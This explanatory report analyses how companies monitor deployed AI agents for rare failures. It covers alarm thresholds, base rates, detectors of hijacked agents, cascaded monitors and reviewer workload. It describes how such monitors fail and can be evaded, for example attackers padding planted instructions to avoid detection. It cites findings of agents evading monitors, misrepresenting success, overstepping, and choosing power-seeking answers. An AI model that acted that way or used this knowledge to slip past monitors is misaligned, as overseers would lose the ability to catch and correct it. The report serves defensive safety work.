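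Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. Underestimates, the dangerous kind of error, made up 34 per cent of forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by a wide margin.

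They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. They forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. A model's choice between two options may not match its behavior as an agent.

A failure that is unlikely on any one query can also become likely across many. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63 per cent.

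The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. Attackers adapt, and users find new uses for a model, so a forecast could be badly wrong in ways that more data from the old queries would not reveal. Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating the highest probability during deployment, which would make it a leading indicator. It would warn of more frequent harmful answers but would not predict what people do with them.

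### Why public incident records can't settle the question

Public databases of AI failures contain the serious cases that any one company lacks. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well such a database tracks real events. They defined six phases in the life of a hazard, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They assigned each month to a phase using self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports, then did the same using the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

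The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for late reporting didn't help much. Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as 85 months, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74, so the exact figures need checking.

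Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database recorded no incidents in 54 per cent of the months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month. California also counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, so the two sources partly measure different things. But a safety team using the database to follow trends would have the same problem.

California also requires companies to report the miles they drive. Incidents in the database stayed roughly level from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could easily be chance (p = 0.274), but nobody could have checked for it without the mileage. Abraham and colleagues did better by reading the reports themselves, and identified when Waymo and Cruise started operating in California and when Cruise stopped. These events changed how many cars were on the road rather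 than how dangerous each car was, and the researchers already knew the industry's history when they read the reports.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities involving AI agents and similar systems. Somebody suffered real harm in 184 of them, or 38 per cent. This doesn't mean that 38 per cent of agent failures cause harm, because the share depends on how each case became public:

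| How the case became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers published another 200 harmless vulnerabilities tomorrow, the share would fall from 38 to 27 per cent without making any agent safer.

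Autonomy may well increase the risk of harm, but the registry's records can't be used to establish that. Among cases in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of those involving assistants and 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous agents. Attacks in real use and failures without an attacker make up 8 per cent of the assistant records and 56 per cent of the autonomous ones, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

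Since the registry has no uneventful sessions, it can't show how likely failure is with or without a minor event. It is more useful for finding candidate precursors and gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker's planted instructions, whereas 92 of the registry's cases had no attacker. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, but this finding is easy to check, and it draws attention to agents that do damage while trying to carry out an ordinary request.

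## Where should the alarm threshold sit when serious failures are rare?

After finding an event worth watching, a company must decide when its monitor should raise an alarm. Most monitors give each session a score, such as an estimated probability that an attacker has hijacked the agent, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. The company may mostly get alarms for sessions in which nothing happened, whereas an airline that lowers its hard-landing threshold from 2.6g to 1.8g still gets landings that exceeded 1.8g.

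### Why most alarms are false

Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are true cases, depends on three numbers. If b is the base rate, the monitor correctly flags b × recall of all sessions and wrongly flags (1 − b) × the false-alarm rate. Therefore:

**precision = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)**

Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions in a day, of which 100 are serious. Its monitor has a recall of 90 per cent, so it catches 90 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, so it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions. Precision is 90 / 10,090, or 0.9 per cent, so a reviewer who opens an alarm has less than a 1 in 100 chance of finding a serious case.

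Better recall would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 serious sessions would have a precision of only 1 per cent. A precision of 50 per cent would allow only 90 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 9 in a million. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor achieved this rate, the company would have to run it on about 333,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm, and someone would first have to establish that all those sessions were harmless.

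The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is serious are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, so the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 111.

Published tests usually assume that bad behaviour is much more common. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, 8.1 per cent of the test sessions are rogue, a rate the paper calls realistic. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5.6 per cent, which gives a precision of 60 per cent. A monitor based on fixed patterns caught 86 per cent but also flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sessions, so its precision was 8.9 per cent, hardly better than picking sessions at random. On the invented day of 10 million sessions, where serious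 cases are far rarer, the judge would raise about 560,000 false alarms to catch 95 of them.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict from an agent's harmless-looking early steps that it will later act unethically. It assumes a base rate of 8 per cent, taken from studies of malicious user requests, which by the paper's own account is only a proxy for how often agents misbehave. Gemma3-27B missed 14 per cent of the unethical cases and had a precision of 35 per cent, while GPT-5.4 missed 31 per cent and had a precision of 100 per cent. Perfect precision on a small test may not hold when failures are rare. Even if GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, and at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 its precision could then be as low as 0.2 per cent.

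How rare a failure is depends on how the company defines it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2 per cent of sessions, and of agents misrepresenting their success in a similar share. At that base rate, the monitor from the invented day would have a precision of about 95 per cent. OpenAI's internal coding agents triggered alerts at a much lower rate, with about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions. Even if all those alerts were false, the false-alarm rate at that level was below 1 in 10,000.

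OpenAI's alert count doesn't show how many cases its monitor missed. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. Airlines make the same check against crew reports, and in both cases it covers only what somebody noticed.

### Good rankings and bad alarms

Researchers often summarise a detector with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

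The base rate has no effect on AUROC, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless for rare events. Suppose that on the invented day, 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions score higher than every serious one, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is 0.999, but that 0.1 per cent is 10,000 sessions, so no threshold can give a precision above 1 per cent.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this problem on agents that had read an attacker's planted instructions. They first examined eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test sets. None varied that share.

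They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions involving email, banking, the web, coding and medicine. They trained most of the detectors on part of the collection and set each threshold to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data. The exception was Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. They ran it with two models and kept its own rule, which flags a session if any step is flagged.

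| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Which tools the agent called, and ten features such as session length | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | The order of the calls, and the same ten features | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word-frequency model | The full text of every step | 0.999 | 76% | None in 825 sessions | At least 77% |
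| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same | 0.817 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

If 20 of every 1,000 sessions are attacked, the logistic regression catches about 15 of them and raises 188 false alarms, even though its AUROC is 0.879. If the attack rate falls to 0.1 per cent, its precision falls to 0.4 per cent. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the last figure because their test set was too small to measure it directly.

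The word-frequency model's apparent success came mostly from learning how the test data were made. "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of the ordinary harmless training sessions and in under 5 per cent of the attacked ones. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the model's AUROC was 0.52 and it flagged nothing. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which had not been trained on either benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.93 there with either Llama or Claude. At a 2 per cent attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo would be about 10 per cent with Llama and 32 per cent with Claude, though the Claude figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 59 per cent.

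A threshold can also stop working when an agent gets new tools. When the researchers hid all the tool names, the logistic regression's false-alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent and the sequence model's from 4.5 to 74 per cent. An attacker could also lower the scores to avoid detection. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the logistic regression's recall from 77 to 3 per cent, although the researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agent. They advise security teams to check a threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alarms.

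### Harmless sessions that look like attacks

Even at a fixed attack rate, precision depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. In AgentDrift's main test, 27 per cent of the harmless sessions were "hard negatives", meaning they resembled attacks. The logistic regression flagged 39 per cent of these but only 12 per cent of the other harmless sessions. At a 2 per cent attack rate, its precision was 7.6 per cent with the original mixture. With no hard negatives, precision was 11.7 per cent, three times the 3.9 per cent it reached when every harmless session was a hard negative.

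Nobody knows the right mixture for a real deployment. A company whose customers test software security will see far more lookalikes than one whose customers write marketing emails. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating the mixture behind every precision figure and reporting the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of harmless session.

Separate rates can also show how to reduce false alarms. On the invented day, nearly all of the 10,000 false alarms might come from 1 per cent of the harmless sessions, if the monitor wrongly flagged a tenth of those. If those sessions were authorised security tests, labelling them in advance would remove most of the false alarms without reducing recall. Raising the threshold would also remove some false alarms, but the monitor would miss more of the serious cases.

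### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A precision of 0.9 per cent can be perfectly acceptable if reviews are cheap and failures are expensive. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give a formula for this, which they apply to problems such as cardiac arrest in hospital. Let k be the cost of responding to one alarm divided by the cost of one failure, and let e be the chance that a response to a true alarm prevents the failure. As a share of what the failures would cost without a monitor, the company saves:

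saving = recall × (e − k / precision)

The monitor is worth having if its precision is above k / e. Suppose a review costs £5, a failure costs £100,000, and reviewing a true case prevents the failure half the time. Then k is 0.00005, e is 0.5, and the break-even precision is 0.01 per cent, or one true alarm in 10,000.

To choose a threshold, the company compares the total cost at each one. These are invented results for the day with 100 serious sessions, which would cost £10 million with no monitor:

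| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Precision | Cost of reviews | Cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 5% | 500,094 | 0.02% | £2.50m | £5.05m | £7.55m |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 100,094 | 0.09% | £0.50m | £5.25m | £5.75m |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 10,090 | 0.9% | £0.05m | £5.50m | £5.55m |
| High | 60% | 0.001% | 160 | 37.5% | Under £0.01m | £7.00m | £7.00m |

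The medium threshold is the cheapest, even though more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false. The high threshold has by far the best precision, but it misses so many cases that it costs £1.45 million more.

All four thresholds have a precision above the break-even point, so any of them would be better than no monitor. To choose between them, the company has to look only at the alarms that each lower threshold adds. Moving from medium to low adds about 90,000 alarms, which cost £450,000 to review. They include five more serious cases, and preventing half of those saves £250,000. The precision among these extra alarms is only 0.006 per cent, which is below the break-even point, so they aren't worth reviewing.

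The best threshold changes with the costs. The low threshold would be cheapest if a failure cost £500,000, and the high one would be cheapest if each alarm took a specialist half a day and cost £200. A company may therefore want a low threshold for a quick automatic check and a higher one for waking an engineer. The calculation also assumes that reviewers read the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, which is unlikely.

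Bulgakov and Turchin point out that the ratio of the two costs is easier to estimate than either cost alone. When a failure would be so bad that even the ratio is a guess, the company can instead calculate how much a failure would have to cost for one threshold to be better than another. With these figures, the medium threshold is better than the low one only if a failure costs less than about £180,000. Managers who choose the medium threshold can check whether they believe a failure would cost less than that.

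### Checking a session at every step

So far each session has had one score. A monitor meant to stop an agent in time has to check it after every step, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent per step and errors are independent, a session of 200 steps has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), and a session of 1,000 steps has about a 63 per cent chance. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures are probably lower. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1 per cent for a whole session of 200 steps, however the errors are related, the company would need a rate of 5 in a million per step.

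Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid this by setting the threshold on whole sessions. The company collects past sessions that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. For each safe session, it takes the most suspicious score at any step, since that score decides whether the session would have raised an alarm. It then chooses the most sensitive threshold at which acceptably few safe sessions would have raised one. This accounts for longer sessions having more chances to produce a suspicious score.

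With n safe sessions, of which a would have raised an alarm, the condition for keeping the false-alarm risk below ε is:

(a + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 counts the next session as if it were also a false alarm. With 999 safe sessions and a limit of 1 per cent, for instance, the company can pick a threshold that would have flagged up to nine of them. This keeps the risk of a false alarm within 1 per cent on average over the sets of past sessions the company could have collected. A stricter version keeps the risk within the limit for, say, 95 per cent of those sets, but requires a less sensitive threshold.

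The guarantee assumes that past and future sessions are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A new model, longer tasks or an attacker who adapts would break this assumption. The method from Schirmer and colleagues also needs correct labels, and many of them if the limit is very low. For a limit of 9 in a million, the company would need more than 111,000 safe sessions with no false alarms.

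A bound on the false-alarm rate also doesn't guarantee precision. On the invented day, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent could still raise 100,000 false alarms. The company can use the same method to bound the share of unsafe sessions it misses, but it then needs at least nine unsafe sessions to calibrate a 10 per cent limit, and at least 99 for a 1 per cent limit. It must also accept whatever false-alarm rate the resulting threshold produces.

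Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on solutions to mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. On the mathematics problems, the monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. How many they caught depended heavily on the score. With a separate model checking each step, they caught more than 90 per cent of one model's wrong answers at a false-alarm rate near 30 per cent. With only that model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to collect, they caught about half. The false-alarm limits in this comparison ran from 5 to 50 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs at the lower rates needed when failures are rare.

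A more complicated monitor adds up evidence as the session goes on. After each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing session than in a successful one. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent, it raises an alarm only if this ratio reaches 100. If the ratio is exact, this limit holds however long the session lasts. In practice the monitor has to learn the ratio from data, and in the mathematics tests one version exceeded its limits of 5 and 10 per cent. These monitors sometimes caught more failures than the simple threshold, but they caught them later.

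### A cheap monitor followed by a costly one

Running a large model on every session is expensive, so many systems screen sessions with a cheaper monitor and send only the suspicious ones to the large model. If an alarm requires both monitors to flag a session, and they make errors independently, the system's recall is the product of the two monitors' recalls, and its false-alarm rate is the product of their false-alarm rates.

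Suppose the first monitor has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the second has the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Together they have a recall of about 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. On the invented day, they would raise 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 47 per cent, and the costly second monitor would check only 1 per cent of the sessions.

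This result depends almost entirely on the two monitors making independent mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for security testing, measures dependence by ρ, the share of the first monitor's mistakes that the second simply repeats. If ρ is just 1 per cent, false alarms in the example rise from 100 to about 1,100 and precision falls from 47 to 8 per cent. If ρ is 100 per cent, the second monitor adds nothing. *Agentic Security* argues that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency".

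Claude Code's auto mode is a partial counterexample, because its two stages use the same model and almost the same prompt. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about the calls the first flagged. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls, and that adding the second cut this to 0.4 per cent. The model evidently corrects many of its quick mistakes when it reasons about them. But the second stage doesn't check the calls the first let through, so it can only add to the misses, which rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent of the 52 real cases of overstepping. The likelihood ratio still improved from about 11 to about 210.

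Monitors that work in different ways should have fewer errors in common. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text, and it takes very little compute to run. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that combining probes with language-model monitors improved results even when the language model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests their errors differ. It proposes sending the cases where the probe's score is least certain to the language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work on misuse detection in which a similar combination achieved most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the probe alone.

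OpenAI also seems to rely partly on a variety of monitors. In the online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone replying for the company said that different monitors, including older models, check every session several times. Older models from the same company may still share some blind spots with the new ones.

People can miss the same dangerous commands that a model misses. In its study of planted dangerous commands, Anthropic also ran its classifier on the 1,053 commands that testers saw. The classifier missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a human check after the classifier would add less than the testers' overall catch rate suggests.

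### Asking for more evidence

A company can also require two conditions at once, as airlines do for terrain warnings. It might raise an alarm only if an agent used a password nobody gave it and changed something on a live system. If each condition is detected in 90 per cent of serious cases and the misses are independent, requiring both lowers recall to 81 per cent. The rule would miss an agent that used the password only to read secret files, however damaging that was. Both conditions can also be wrong for the same reason. For example, an outdated access list might make both a newly approved password and a newly approved system look forbidden.

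Confirmation over time means waiting for a second suspicious step. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent per step and errors are independent, a harmless session of 200 steps has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.02 per cent chance of two in a row. However, a monitor that misinterprets a task at one step will often misinterpret it at the next. If a false flag is followed by another 30 per cent of the time, the chance of two in a row rises to about 4 per cent.

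Waiting also takes time that the company may not have. An agent can delete a database with one command, and a rule that requires a second suspicious step would never catch it. Waiting makes more sense for slow problems, such as an agent that keeps trying to get around a block.

### Alarms on groups of sessions

A company can also track how often its monitor flags a group of sessions, such as all those from one account. Suppose an account runs 1,000 sessions a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it should get about one false flag a day. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a day is about 1 in 9 million. A company with 10,000 such accounts could set the alarm at ten flags per account per day and expect a false alarm about once every two and a half years. The monitor would therefore be very good at finding an account that regularly misuses the system, even though it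 is nearly useless for judging single sessions.

The independence assumption matters here too, since one unusual but harmless project could trigger the monitor all day. A group alarm can also miss an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts, and a single catastrophic session in an otherwise quiet account will never trigger it.

Larger groups make slow changes easier to see, in principle. If the number of serious sessions across the company doubled from 100 to 200 a day, daily alarms would rise from about 10,090 to 10,180. The daily count varies by about 100 either way by chance, so nobody would notice the increase on the first day. Over a month, it would add up to 2,700 alarms against a chance variation of about 550, a clear signal if nothing else has changed. But a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.101 per cent would add 100 alarms a day, slightly more than the 90 from the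 doubling. A small change in what customers ask for could easily cause that rise, and collecting data for longer wouldn't show which of the two had happened. Someone would have to read a random sample of the flagged sessions to see whether the share of true cases had risen.

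## How many alarms can reviewers handle before they miss the real ones?

On the invented day of 10 million sessions, the medium threshold produced 10,090 alarms, of which 90 were real. If a reviewer needs five minutes to read a session and decide, reviewing the day's alarms takes about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts. Alarms also come at weekends, so a company would need about 147 reviewers working five days a week, before allowing for holidays. Each reviewer would read 96 alarms in a shift and see, on average, fewer than one real case.

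Five minutes is ample time to review a short chat but far too little for a long agent session. A log of 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words, which would take about five hours to read in full.

### When alarms outnumber reviewers

If the company pays for 90 shifts a day instead of 105, its reviewers can read 8,640 alarms a day, leaving 1,450 unread. After 30 days the backlog is 43,500 alarms, and a team that reads them in order is five days behind. If the company discards the unread alarms instead, about 14 per cent of all alarms never get a decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of methods in computer security, calls this share the uninvestigated rate.

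Queues also form when there are just enough reviewers, because alarms arrive unevenly. In the simplest model, one reviewer handles alarms that arrive at random, and reviews vary in length but take five minutes on average. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait is:

wait = 5 minutes × u / (1 − u)

An alarm waits 20 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, 45 minutes at 90 per cent, and 95 minutes at 95 per cent. Large teams that share one queue have much shorter waits, but these also rise steeply near full capacity. A company that wants quick responses therefore has to pay reviewers for some idle time.

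Reviewers can save time by reading a random sample of the alarms. Reading 2,000 of the 10,090 takes 21 shifts and finds about 18 of the 90 real cases. Nobody responds to the other 72, so the share of serious sessions that the company catches falls from 90 to 18 per cent. The sample is still good enough to estimate the monitor's precision, which comes out at 0.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent.

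If the monitor's scores are informative, it makes more sense for reviewers to start with the highest-scoring alarms. In the earlier example, the top 160 alarms included 60 real cases, and reading all 160 would take about 13 hours. But if the monitor always gives a certain kind of failure a low score, reviewers who read only the top alarms will never see it, so part of the sample should still be random.

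### What hospitals have measured

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Hospitals have measured it more than most workplaces because bedside monitors raise so many alarms.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day (apparently counting only occupied beds). Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms warning of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to treat.

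Other hospitals have similar problems. Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, reviewed 32 studies and found that between 74 and 99 per cent of alarms needed no action. Only two of the studies, both small, tested whether nurses with more alarms responded more slowly.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and timed how long each took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm. They then grouped these alarms by how many needless ones the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

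| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

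In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower in the group with the most needless alarms, though that group contained only 27 critical alarms. On the ward, only the slowest responses got slower. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses or how ill the patients were. A nurse who has just checked a child several times may also have a good reason to finish another task first.

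A larger study by Bonafide and others weakens the case. They filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours, and according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, so they were evidently choosing which to answer quickly. However, AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) notes that fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms needed action. Nurses who have worked with such alarms for years may respond slowly to most of them, however many they heard in the past two hours, and this comparison wouldn't detect that.

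In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) also found that alarm volume had a small effect on how quickly staff confirmed the most serious alarms. Across 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments, staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and this rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds and rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms per hour. Part of the gap between the medians may come from the equipment, because low-severity alarms go quiet by themselves if the patient's readings return to normal. Confirming an alarm doesn't mean treating the patient, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were true.

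Hospitals have far too many alarms that need no action, but it is much less clear how much each extra alarm slows people down. Studies don't agree on what to measure, and Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, found no common definition of alarm fatigue. People could respond slowly because they don't believe the alarm, which better precision helps with, or because they have too much to do, which more staff would help with.

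The closest AI evidence is an Anthropic test in which testers rejected planted dangerous commands less often later in a session. Those testers were approving actions as they worked, so professional reviewers whose only job is to read alarms might do better, or might get bored sooner.

### Do fewer alarms make people safer?

Alarms are fairly easy to reduce but harder to reduce safely, as a 1997 randomised trial in Paine and colleagues' review shows. It covered patients recovering from anaesthesia, whose monitors normally sounded when blood oxygen fell below 90 per cent. Lowering the limit to 85 per cent reduced alarms by 61 per cent, but the share of patients whose oxygen was truly low for more than a minute rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The researchers calculated that keeping the 90 per cent limit and waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would have cut alarms by a similar amount. The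 wait would also have delayed warnings of sudden, severe drops.

Other results are more encouraging. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, a randomised trial of alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up, found that wards using the alarms heavily could use them less without doing worse than usual care by more than the trial's allowed margin. The trial could not establish whether removing the alarms entirely was equally safe, or whether they prevented falls at all.

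Much of the remaining evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons at single hospitals. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* includes one study in which adjusting heart and breathing alarm limits by 15 per cent cut needless alarms by 43 per cent with no reported loss of safety. Small studies like this can easily miss a rare harm. New settings may not be enough. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found that new defaults and standard training did not sufficiently reduce alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit.

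Computer security teams do work closer to an AI reviewer's, but the best-known figure for their false alarms is weak evidence. Several recent papers, including *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), cite a 2022 study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic with "99% false positives" in its title. It is a qualitative study of analysts' perspectives, so the figure shouldn't be read as a measured false-alarm rate for the industry.

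### Making the load bearable

The most useful step is to stop treating every alarm alike. The San Francisco hospital's monitors had four grades, from a "crisis" alarm that beeps continually to a silent text message, and the hospital had moved some conditions to a different grade from the one the manufacturer chose. An AI company could grade the 10,090 alarms with severity levels like those defined earlier. The numbers here are invented:

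| Level | Alarms a day | Response | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | Software pauses the session, and an engineer looks within 15 minutes | 10 hours (an hour each) |
| 2 | 80 | A person reads each one the same day | 20 hours (15 minutes each) |
| 1 | 1,000 | A language model reads each one first and passes on 1 in 10 | 8 hours (5 minutes each) |
| 0 | 9,000 | Software counts them, and people read 1 in 100 | 8 hours (5 minutes each) |

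The total is about 46 hours, which is just under six shifts instead of 105. This saving depends on the grades being right. If 45 of the 90 real cases were at level 0, reviewers would usually find one of them at most. This could easily happen because severity levels don't measure risk.

Merging repeated alarms also saves time. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors signal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can last for days, only when it starts and stops. Similarly, if an agent hits the same block 40 times, a reviewer needs one case with a count of 40. The software should reopen the case if the agent then tries something different, because merging could otherwise hide the one attempt that succeeded.

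An automatic first review can remove most of the remaining work, but it will wrongly close some real cases. If it closed 90 per cent of the 10,000 false alarms and 5 per cent of the 90 real ones, people would have about 1,085 alarms to read, or 11 shifts of work, and would miss four or five real cases a day. People should therefore also read a random sample of the closed alarms. Security researchers are testing language models in this role, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studies how the models' investigations go wrong.

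Thresholds and exceptions also need regular review. When a detection rule keeps raising the same false alarm, a security team often adds an exception for it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* found that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. If somebody later uses a trusted test account for real work, an exception for that account keeps the rule from flagging that work. One remedy is to give every exception an owner and an expiry date, and to run the rule periodically without its exceptions to see what it would have caught.

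AI companies already use some of these practices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes providers that screen conversations with fast classifiers, send flagged ones to slower, more thorough classifiers, and periodically run other monitors over stored logs. People still have to check many of the resulting alerts. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard way to classify AI incidents, so one company's "high severity" may be another's "medium".

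The load can also be small. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from five months of internal coding average about seven a day, which one person could review in little more than half an hour at five minutes each. Claude Code's auto mode leaves most blocks to the agent and the user instead of a central review team. This saves reviewers' time, but the user may be less able than a trained reviewer to recognise a dangerous pattern.

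### The cost of too few alarms

A company can reduce reviewers' workload by raising its thresholds or switching monitors off, but then customers may be the first to find its failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3 per cent of them, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7 per cent.

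These were mainly reliability problems, such as slow responses, failed deployments and poor answers, so the figure doesn't show how often monitors miss a dangerous agent. It also isn't quite a miss rate, because a monitor might have caught some problems shortly after a person reported them, and incidents that nobody noticed aren't counted. Removing false reports from both groups, using the rates in the study, raises the human share only to about 39 per cent.

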